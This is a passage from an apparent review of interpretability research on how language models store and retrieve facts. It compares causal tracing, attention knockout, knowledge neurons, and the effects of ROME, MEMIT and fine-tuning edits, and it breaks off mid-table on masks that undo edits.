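Causal tracing locates useful information but doesn't show how it reaches the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed that information through GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

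Geva and colleagues mainly used attention knockout. Before the softmax turns a head's scores into weights, the researcher sets the score for one pair of positions to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. The later position then cannot read from the earlier one at that layer. Because information could still pass between them at neighbouring layers, Geva and colleagues blocked a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

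Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by as much as 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the critical layers were earlier. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

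To see what the subject's position held by then, Geva and colleagues multiplied its vector by the model's output matrix, as if it had come from the final layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "suit". They then measured the share of the 50 that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2 it was only 4.1 per cent for the average of the name's initial vectors, so most of the increase came from the layers. Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's position cut the share by about 88 per cent on average, whereas cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

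The last step is extraction. In 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last position whose top-scoring token was the model's final answer. MLP layers did this for 31.3 per cent. At the moment of extraction, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th, on average, among the tokens scored from the subject's vector, so the attention layers were not simply copying the top-ranked token.

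The account that emerges has three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the end of its name.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last token.
3. Attention heads at the last token use it to extract the right attribute from the subject's position.

In the Marie Curie prompt, the first step, fact lookup, draws on storage, and the other two steps belong to retrieval. ROME and MEMIT make their edits where the first step happens.

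The evidence for the first step relies on reading intermediate vectors with the output matrix, which the model applies only after the last layer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation and that it works worst in the early layers. A more flexible option is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from the model's activations. Hochman and colleagues cite work in which, for many relations, an approximately linear map recovers attributes from the vector at the end of a name. But a probe trained on Curie's vector paired with "radium" may have memorised the pair, so a fair test uses subjects that were absent from its training. Niu and colleagues describe this as a common dilemma, in which a result may reflect the language model or the probe's training. Even a perfect probe shows only that a vector contains the information. Showing that the model uses it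 requires changing the vector and checking whether the answer changes.

### Attention heads that hold facts

In the three-step account, attention heads read facts that all come from MLP layers. Geva and colleagues found evidence in the heads' weights that complicates this account. Two of a head's matrices determine what it writes when it reads a given token. Multiplying them together and placing the result between the model's token vectors gives a table that links every token in the vocabulary to every other. For 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, some head's table listed the right attribute among the top ten entries for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, most of them in the upper half of the network, and the heads with the most links held hundreds.

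A head like this could turn "Curie" into "radium" even if no MLP layer had added anything about radium to the vector for "Curie". The table uses the tokens' initial vectors, whereas a real head receives vectors that earlier layers have changed, so the actual link may be weaker or stronger. On the first of the three readings of "without changing retrieval", the reading weights keep their old values. If some heads also store the old fact, an MLP edit that leaves those weights unchanged also leaves part of the stored fact in place, and has to outweigh that part instead of replacing it.

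### Several contributions to one score

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked more closely at what the heads contribute. They studied mainly Pythia-2.8b, using a small set of handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their method, direct logit attribution, relies on the final vector being a sum of the components' contributions. Apart from a rescaling step, the map from that vector to the output scores is linear, so one can apply it to each contribution separately and see how much that component contributed to the score for "Italy". A head's output is also a weighted sum over the positions it reads from, so one can split its contribution to the score between the subject and the relation.

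Some attention heads drew almost entirely on the subject and raised the scores of its attributes, even those irrelevant to the prompt. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still raised the score for "basketball". Other heads drew on the relation and raised the scores of many countries regardless of the subject. A third group did both, and the MLP layers at the last token also raised the scores of whole categories, such as countries or sports.

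An example with invented numbers shows how these contributions can produce the right answer although neither source is reliable alone:

| Source of points | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Heads that read the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The subject heads raise the scores of both Italy and Rome, while the relation heads raise the scores of both Italy and Spain. Both groups are needed to single out Italy, because it is the only answer that both raise.

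Direct logit attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the score, so a head that matters because a later layer uses its output would look unimportant. Chughtai and colleagues therefore backed up their claim about the relation heads by replacing the outputs of the top few, and performance did not fall on average. They report similar mechanisms in other models, though relation heads in larger models may depend more on the subject.

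If this picture holds for the prompt about Curie, heads that read "element" will raise the scores of both "radium" and "neon", whatever the model stores about her. After an edit, "radium" may keep a fairly high score even if no link from Curie to radium remains. A test for a surviving link therefore has to compare the score of "radium" with the scores of elements she had nothing to do with, such as argon, rather than with zero.

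### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2022), whose work Niu and colleagues re-examined, proposed a much more precise location. They claimed that a fact depends on a handful of MLP neurons, typically two to five in the top layers, and called them knowledge neurons. (A neuron here is one of the numbers in an MLP layer's inner list, or one memory cell in the terms of the previous section.)

To find them, one scores each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value w and adding up the effect on the answer along the way:

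score = w ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ

P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is x and all other neurons behave as usual, and P′ is its derivative. For a single neuron, integrating P′ from 0 to the usual activation w gives a score of P(w) − P(0), which is the probability the model loses when the neuron is switched off. The neurons were chosen for this effect, so finding that suppressing them lowers the probability on the same prompts is not independent confirmation. The small number of neurons is also partly a result of the procedure. Niu and colleagues describe it as keeping the neurons that score highly on a large enough share of prompts, starting at 70 per cent, and adjusting this share until between two and five neurons remain.

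Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, an older language model, they found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "several" and "both", which had played no part in the search. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but more often appears with a plural one. The neuron seems to track which words occur together as well as a rule of grammar. Suppression reversed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's predictions on the grammatical tests. In earlier evaluations they cite, editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

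From this they conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few neurons contain a fact, but weaker evidence against MLP storage in general. If a fact is spread over many neurons, with more of it in the attention heads, then switching off five neurons should lower the fact's probability without changing the answer, which is what happened. Whether the stored patterns count as knowledge depends on how strictly one defines knowledge, but storage in the sense used here is a weaker requirement.

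A full explanation of lookup would show how particular neurons turn a name into an attribute. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer recall at this level in a series of posts called *Fact Finding*. Hochman and colleagues cite their work for the step before lookup, in which early attention layers gather the tokens of a name at its last position. This step is necessary because "Curie" alone could mean Marie or Pierre. An MLP layer therefore depends on earlier attention to look up the right person, so even the start of the process doesn't divide neatly between one component that stores information and another that moves it.

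### Redundant paths

Hochman and colleagues, whose search for the layers a fact needs was described earlier, tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 prompts each. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they took the vector at Merkel's name after some layer and fed it to all the higher layers in place of the name's usual vectors. If the model still answered "German", the name needed no further processing. On average, this point came after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

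They then checked which of the layers up to that point were necessary by giving the others the activations for a different person, such as Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, and a third of the paths in Llama and 79 per cent in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When they continued the search to the top of the network, they found a different sufficient path for 80 per cent of the facts in Llama and 83 per cent in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and typically ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen.

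The results also suggest that lookup and extraction overlap. If lookup finished before extraction began, the finished vector at Merkel's name should be enough by itself. Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers this vector and the earlier layers activations for the other person. Llama then failed in 44.5 per cent of cases and Qwen in 56 per cent. Information had evidently been passing from the name to later tokens before the name's vector was complete.

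Even if processing at the name ends early, that doesn't prove the attribute is already in the vector. A head in a later layer could still turn the name into the answer using its own weights, as in GPT-2. The depth of the alternative paths also depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier vector for Merkel instead of one for Gates, the alternative paths in Llama ended near layer 18 instead of 14. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may never use these paths without intervention. The paths still matter for editing because an edit is also an intervention, and if it blocks the usual path, one that is normally unused could supply the old object.

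### Different weights for different kinds of question

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, argue that models also keep a fact in separate forms for different kinds of question, such as open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple-choice tests. Unlike redundant copies, these forms would not be interchangeable.

Elhelo and colleagues first tested whether every format draws on the same store. If so, a model that can give a fact in one format and is generally competent in another should be able to give the fact in the second format too. They followed 230 facts through 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B that its developers had published from different points in training, which gave 1,031 cases for testing this prediction. It failed in 47.9 per cent of them. A larger model with 32 billion parameters gave a similar figure.

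A shared store could still produce this result if some facts were harder to read out in certain formats, so Elhelo and colleagues looked inside four other models in their second experiment. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask that picks out a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons. The training favoured sets that met three conditions: switching the set off destroys the answer, copying its activations into a run where placeholders hide the subject restores the answer, and neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

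Such sets exist. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format, and by no more than 8 per cent elsewhere. Copying its activations recovered 69 to about 100 per cent of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject.

The sets that Elhelo and colleagues found matter to one fact in one format, so they fit neither side of the division between storage and retrieval. A general store for the link between France and French should matter to every question about that link, and a general reader for multiple-choice questions should matter to every fact. But the sets do not completely account for the fact. In the formats where accuracy fell by only 29 per cent, the rest of the network could still answer most of the time, and some of what it used may be common to all formats. Multiple-choice and true-or-false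 questions were the hardest to isolate, which also suggests some sharing.

Reasoning in steps appears to draw on several of these sets at once. On a task about which countries landmarks are in, switching off a format's own set lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when it answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when it could reason first. Switching off the most damaging set from another format lowered accuracy by at most 8 per cent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 per cent for answers after reasoning. Elhelo and colleagues infer that an edit aimed at one format may leave the fact intact in others. If so, a model edited with ROME, which fits its new value to a single sentence about Curie, would give "neon" as a completion but "radium" in a multiple-choice test.

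### Facts that models encode but cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues studied the same problem with their behavioural test for encoded and known facts. They ran their benchmark, WikiProfile, on 13 models with and without "thinking" (the chance to write out intermediate steps) and collected eight answers to each question. The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts, but even they failed to recall a quarter or more of them without thinking.

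Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded when the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only when it passes all four of another set. A model that passed each task with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, would count as encoding 99 per cent of facts but knowing only 66 per cent, even if context made no difference. This example exaggerates the effect because tasks about the same fact are not independent, but the size of the gap alone still can't measure how much knowledge the model stores but can't retrieve.

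Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3 per cent of those from the obscure ones. Rarity thus made facts much harder to recall but hardly affected whether the model had encoded them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model failed to encode fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion, but recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Rewording had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests.

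The direction of the question mattered more. The models had trouble with reversed questions, which ask for the subject, but not when they were given multiple-choice options. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The three-step account allows another explanation, which requires only the forward link. The options put the subject's name into the prompt, so the model can look up that name and check whether its attributes match the question.

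Models designed for thinking used it to recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Thinking helped with no more than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Since the questions do not require step-by-step deduction, Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps the model find what it has already stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) supports this with an experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model's reasoning seldom contained a derivation and more often listed candidate answers or related facts. Adding those related facts to the prompt helped considerably more than adding dummy text, even with reasoning switched off.

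A model that gives a fact in one context and not in another has the same weights both times, so the failure can't mean that the weights lack the information altogether. In this sense, storage and access are separable. But the failure could have at least three causes. A bare question may produce a vector at the subject's name that doesn't match the keys in the MLP layers, so lookup fails. Lookup may also succeed, but the attention heads may then extract the wrong attribute. Or, if Elhelo and colleagues are right, the weights that complete a Wikipedia passage may differ from those that answer a question, in which case the fact is missing from the second set and the "failure of recall" is partly a failure of storage. Calderon and colleagues could include GPT-5 and Gemini 3, whose weights are not public, because they worked only with the models' answers, which would be the same under all three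 causes.

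## Experiments that edit different parts of a model and compare the results

If the link between Curie and radium is stored in a few layers, an edit to those layers should work better than the same edit elsewhere. Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer on this assumption, but they compared tracing and editing only on averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact and found almost no connection between a layer's tracing result and how well editing that layer worked.

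### The same edit at different layers

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts from CounterFact, the set of prompts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, and kept only facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They ran ROME on each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's default for GPT-J. They scored each edit by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

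where p is the probability of the new object. An edit that raises this probability from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible rise. For the tracing effect, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers in a corrupted run and recorded what share of the lost probability came back.

Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit this model. (Hase and colleagues count from 1, so these are layers 3 to 8 in the MEMIT paper.) Some facts seemed to lie in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, but ROME still changed them. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at all other layers except the last. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a strong tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all the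 edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

The 94.7 per cent comes mainly from the last layer, layer 28. The regression's reported errors imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. Since every other layer averaged above 0.96, edits at layer 28 must have scored close to zero to produce a spread that wide. This makes sense because no attention head remains after the last MLP layer to carry the change from the subject's name to the position where the model answers. At the other layers, nearly every edit scored close to 1, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

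Rephrased prompts are a better test because their scores vary more. On these prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect still explained just 2.4 percentage points more. On an overall score that also counted damage to similar subjects, edits to facts with a stronger tracing effect scored somewhat lower at most layers. So the high scores on the original prompt don't account for the weak link between tracing and editing success.

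Most facts may be so spread out that any edited layer holds part of them. To check this, Hase and colleagues picked 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 points. They also got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a set of ordinary questions instead of CounterFact, and with a different localisation method that sets activations to zero.

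### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

Tracing restores a true answer in a corrupted run, while the standard edit installs a false answer in a clean run. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the editing problem, each with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. (Fine-tuning means further training, here with a limit on how much any weight may change.) The table gives the largest contribution of tracing under any of the four methods. The prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

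| Kind of edit | What the edit tries to do | Most that tracing adds to the variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the standard edit) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run more probable | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 points |
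| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more probable while noise hides the university's name | 3.2 points |

Location ought to matter most in the Fact Erasure variant, since deleting something normally means finding it first. But the score improves with any fall in the probability of "Spain", and an edit can cause that by making other answers more likely, without changing the link.

Only Fact Forcing showed a clear positive relationship, and only with fine-tuning. Tracing added 0.3 points with ROME and 0.9 with MEMIT. Some relationship is unsurprising here, because the edit has to repair the same noisy run that tracing repairs. Even so, editing an early-to-middle layer for every fact would have worked better than choosing layers from the tracing results.

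### How an edit can succeed in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can "override" information from another layer. A single edited layer might outweigh what five or ten others have added to the residual stream. They sum up their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this hypothesis puzzling because reordering a transformer's layers seriously damages the model, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream.

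The effect of an override depends on which layer is edited. Suppose layers 16 to 20 supply the link from Curie to radium. An edit at layer 6 changes the vector at her name before it reaches those layers, so it may no longer match the keys that used to return radium. If it doesn't match, the model no longer retrieves the old link. If the edit is at layer 21, the model retrieves radium as before and then adds something that outweighs it. Neither edit changes the weights that store the fact. Hase and colleagues write in their abstract that such edits change "how a fact is stored", but their scores measure only what the model answers.

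The mismatch could also arise because tracing doesn't find where facts are stored. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, tracing located the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. These are a few hand-picked prompts, but a single stored link should not move when the wording changes. Hase's experiment can't distinguish a fact that an edit has overridden from a fact that tracing has put in the wrong place. Hase and colleagues conclude only that tracing shows where activations carry information, not where it is best to intervene.

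Researchers have often taken a successful edit as evidence that they had found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on truthfulness instead of individual facts. They used a probe to select the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads most closely tied to truthful answers. With a simple intervention, changing these heads worked much better than changing 16 random ones. But when they searched for the best possible intervention at each site, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones. They also tried 24 single heads and found five that each worked as well as fine-tuning across the model, none of which had stood out in the probe. Truthfulness is a general tendency and may be easier to steer from anywhere than the link between two names. Still, the experiment shows that a difference between sites can come from a weak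 editing method and disappear with a stronger one.

### Newer models and other architectures

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, extended the comparison to LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, as well as GPT-2 XL. Using a corrected version of ROME, they edited every fact at every layer and measured the gain from choosing the best layer for each fact instead of using one fixed layer for all of them. The gain was usually small. On one set of questions, a fixed layer in GPT-2 XL scored 99.9 per cent, against 100 per cent for the best layer per fact. The gap was largest on a set of biographies, where a fixed layer scored 82.6 per cent, the best layer per fact scored 89.0 per cent, and a layer chosen by causal tracing scored only 68.9 per cent.

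Even if edits work well at one fixed layer, the model probably doesn't store all its facts there. In Gemma3-12B, edits to CounterFact prompts scored 99.4 per cent at layer 8 and 100 per cent at layer 35, which would be hard to explain if one layer held all the facts. For rephrased prompts, the best layer was layer 40. Tracing was still of some use, since the layers it chose did better than random ones in a further test. Datta and colleagues propose replacing it with a method that compares gradients for the old and new answers. On GPT-2 XL, this method improved on tracing by about 2 per cent on average.

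Two other studies report a closer match between tracing and editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked words in any order instead of from left to right. It reports a correlation across layers between the tracing effect and the success of edits of 0.98 for one such model, LLaDA, and 0.33 for another, Dream. The correlation is lower for Dream because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that take speech as input, edits worked better at the layers and words with higher tracing effects.

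These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, which concern a different question. A correlation of 0.98 across layers means that layers with high average tracing effects also tend to be good layers to edit. Hase and colleagues asked whether, at a given layer, the facts with the strongest tracing effects are the easiest to edit. The correlation across layers could arise just because MLP outputs at early and middle layers influence much of the later computation, regardless of what they store.

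### Editing only the lookup layers

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the value of localisation depends on the method used. Causal tracing and its faster approximation, attribution patching, both score a component by its effect on the output. Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour the components that extract an attribute and turn it into an answer. Editing those components could change the answer to one kind of prompt while leaving the fact available to others. They proposed identifying the stages of recall first and then training only the MLP layers responsible for fact lookup.

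Guo and colleagues worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and used fine-tuning instead of ROME. They trained each model to give the new answers, keep the old answers to all other facts, and still predict ordinary text, but let training change only the chosen weights. In the main experiment, they tried to change the sport of 16 or 64 athletes to a wrong one, chosen from basketball, baseball and football. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations, and treated the layers where accuracy rose steeply as the lookup layers. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. For a second experiment with 16 or 64 CounterFact facts, they used path patching to find the MLP layers that feed the extraction parts.

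Edits worked almost perfectly on the prompts used in training, whichever weights were changed. This agrees with Hase's finding that success on the edited prompt is a poor guide to where a fact is stored. On multiple-choice questions, however, the models picked the athlete's new sport more often after lookup edits than after any other edit, by a margin of more than 40 per cent. Lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact facts. Training had used only sentence completions, so the change in the early MLP layers evidently carried over to a format not used in training. This should not have happened if the models kept a wholly separate copy of the fact for each format.

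A related experiment, which trained a model to forget that basketball players play basketball, gives exact figures:

| Weights open to training | Correct sport on the direct prompt | Correct sport in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
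| All MLP layers | 0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% |

In the first row, the answer changed but the knowledge was clearly still available. The model no longer gave the original sport on the direct prompt, yet it chose that sport from a list of four more than three times in four. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and training the whole model or all the MLP layers brought the figure down to about that level, as training the lookup layers did. The table is therefore better evidence against choosing weights by their effect on the output than for choosing the lookup layers.

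Guo and colleagues then tested whether the old facts would return with a little retraining. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. One athlete's sport reveals little about another's, so correct answers about the second half should come mostly from what the edit had left in the weights. Up to 63 per cent of the forgotten answers returned after edits chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would give 33 per cent.

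The test distinguished between edits in only one of the tasks. When a whole sport had been changed to golf, every model relearned everything, because the first half of the athletes revealed the answer for the second. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7 per cent, whichever weights had been edited. In the task where the test worked, Guo and colleagues describe edits to the whole model, to all MLP layers or to random MLP layers as competitive with lookup edits. Editing the weights chosen by causal tracing therefore left the old facts easy to recover, but an editor could apparently avoid this without finding the lookup layers.

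The probes give a more direct view of the old fact. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose sport had not changed and then applied them to the edited ones. After edits chosen by their effect on the output, the probes could still read the original sport from the early layers, with an accuracy of almost 100 per cent at the peak. After lookup edits they found the original sport least often, and the new one appeared earlier and more steadily. (In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or all MLP layers did about as well.)

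Part of this contrast is automatic. Changing late layers cannot affect the activations of earlier ones, so wherever tracing had picked late layers, as it mostly did in Gemma-7B, the early layers had to look the same as before. The finding still confirms that these models looked up the old sport and then gave a different answer, so the edit changed retrieval and not storage. The conclusion is less certain for lookup edits. The probes show that a particular readable trace of the old sport is gone, but Guo and colleagues picked the layers to edit by looking for that same trace.

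Their claim that edits chosen by output effects alter the extraction parts more than the lookup layers is weaker than it sounds. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching did select 60 per cent of the extraction MLPs and only 9 per cent of the lookup layers. Causal tracing selected 30 per cent of the extraction MLPs but 36 per cent of the lookup layers. To see which weights an edit would use, Guo and colleagues trained a mask that switches off about six million of them:

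| Weights chosen by | Extraction heads switched off | Extraction MLPs switched off | Lookup MLPs switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.60% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Causal tracing | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| No restriction | 1.3% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The differences are tiny except for the attention heads in the first and last rows. For causal tracing, the heads lost a smaller share than the lookup layers. Switching weights off also differs from fine-tuning them.

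The results also don't carry over directly to ROME. The lookup layers in the CounterFact experiment contained about 1.1 billion weights, and training could adjust all of them to install a few dozen facts while a separate term protected the rest. ROME is far more constrained in what it can change, so its edit may not hold when the format changes, even if the edit is made in a lookup layer. The choice of lookup layers also involved judgement. Guo and colleagues found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how readable the sport was, but left them out because they could have had other functions.

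There is no independent record against which to check a choice of where to edit. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that scoring one localisation method by its agreement with another is circular, since both may be wrong. The same problem arises in research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge instead of replacing it. In controlled experiments, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found no strictly determined set of weights that a model must change to forget something.

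Other work finds that location matters. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Standard unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running, whereas deleting them removed the knowledge. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, combines causal tracing with tests on the weights. It reports that the MLP layers it located were important for forgetting one person's identity when the unlearning method had no examples of what the model should remember. These results are compatible with Lee's if edits to many different sets of weights can stop a model from giving an answer but only some of those edits remove what the answer depends on.

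### Editing from the relation's side

One can also keep the layer fixed and change which part of the fact the edit targets, as Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) did with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*. Suppose we want to change Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila. The usual edit makes the model complete "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is" with "Manila". An edit that targets the relation makes the model complete "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city" and stop giving that answer for Lyon and Beirut. If both edits rewrote the same stored link, each should also change the answer to the other's prompt.

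The table shows the results for ROME in GPT-2 XL. The percentages are the share of cases in which the model preferred the intended answer, and the figures in brackets are that answer's average lead in percentage points.

| Edit | Prompts that ask for the object | Prompts that ask for the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a new object | 99.9% (+97.9) | 96.1% (+0.2) |
| Installs a new relation | 27.9% (−3.7) | 100.0% (+86.7) |

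The 96.1 per cent is weak evidence of successful transfer because the lead is only a fifth of a point. Editing through knowledge neurons succeeded on its own prompts only 30 per cent of the time but still reached 83 per cent on the relation prompts, so most of these cases probably reveal little about the edit. In the other direction, transfer clearly failed. After an edit that made the model call Manila Lyon's twin city, it usually still preferred "Beirut" when asked for the twin city. The results for GPT-J followed the same pattern.

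Wei and colleagues infer that models store knowledge about entities and knowledge about relations in different places. They repeated causal tracing, adding noise to the relation words instead of the subject words, and found large effects in the middle attention layers of GPT-2 XL. They conclude that attention also stores relational knowledge, and that editing methods get poor results because they don't change it. But attention would show the same effects if it only carried information about the relation to the end of the prompt, which is part of retrieval in the three-step account. Wei and colleagues did not test whether editing the attention layers improves transfer.

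The failure to transfer suggests that ROME installed an answer to one kind of question rather than a link that every question about Lyon and Manila can use. How much this counts against ROME depends on whether facts learned in training also fail to transfer, which Wei and colleagues do not report.

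## What changes inside a model after an edit

The experiments so far mainly tested the answers that edited models give. Another test is to run the original and edited models on the same prompt and compare them component by component. If ROME has changed only what the model stores about Curie, the attention heads that used to carry "radium" to the end of the prompt should now carry "neon" about as strongly. If the edit overrides retrieval, something on the path to the answer should look abnormal. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports an abnormality in the later attention layers, and also reports that setting a small share of the edited weights to zero restores most of the old facts.

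### Dividing a score among components

One can split the score of an answer by direct logit attribution, as Chughtai and colleagues did for unedited models. Let w be the row of the output matrix for "neon", aℓ the output of the attention heads in layer ℓ, and mℓ the output of the MLP layer. Leaving out the final rescaling,

score(neon) = w·h₀ + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + … + (w·a_L + w·m_L)

where every vector comes from the last position of the prompt and h₀ is the initial vector there. *One Mask to Rule Them All* compares these terms before and after an edit.

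An attention term can grow for two reasons, which the score alone doesn't distinguish. Suppose a head gives Curie's name a weight of 0.2, and the information at that position is worth 5 points to "neon", so the head adds 1 point. An edit could raise this to 4 points by increasing the weight to 0.8, which changes how the model attends. It could also raise it to 4 points by making the information worth 20 points while the weight stays at 0.2, which strengthens the signal without changing attention.

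*The Anatomy of an Edit* measures contributions in log-probability instead. If h is the residual stream just before a component adds its output c, the component's contribution to an answer y is

C(y) = log P(y | h + c) − log P(y | h)

and the effect of the edit is C(y) in the edited model minus C(y) in the original. This measure depends on what is already in the stream. Suppose "neon" and "radium" are the only candidates and start level, and an attention layer adds 3 points to "neon". Its probability rises from 50 to 95 per cent, a contribution of 0.64. If a later layer adds another 3 points, the contribution is only 0.05, because there is little probability left to gain. Meanwhile, the first of these additions has lowered the log-probability of "radium" by 2.36. By this measure a layer can seem to suppress the old object without writing anything against it.

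### One mask for thousands of edits

The mask in *One Mask to Rule Them All* is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps each weight whose mask entry is one and sets the rest to zero. This doesn't restore any weight to its value before the edit.

Training adjusts the mask, and nothing else, to reduce

β·KL + max(0, share of zeros − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − [log P(old) − log P(new)])

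KL measures how much the masked model's predictions differ from those of the unedited model, and β scales it. The second term penalizes removing more than a tenth of the weights. The third term becomes zero once the old object is about 20 times as probable as the new one.

For ROME, the mask was trained on 3,000 separate edits to CounterFact facts from ten relations and tested on 1,700 other facts from the same relations. Each training edit had its own edited matrix. If every edit depended on different weights, no single mask could reverse them all. The MEMIT experiment was less varied. It used one batch of 1,000 edits for training and another for testing, with a mask on only the last of the edited layers.

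The next table gives the results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method and model | Weights set to zero | Prefers old object, training edits | Prefers old object, unseen edits | Same top answer as unedited model, unseen edits | Perplexity: unedited → edited → masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% | 17.80 → 44.51 → 25.68 |
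| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% | 9.46 → 9.59 → 10.14 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% | 7.43 → 8.07 → 7.76 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% | 17.80 → 17.90 → 19.00 |
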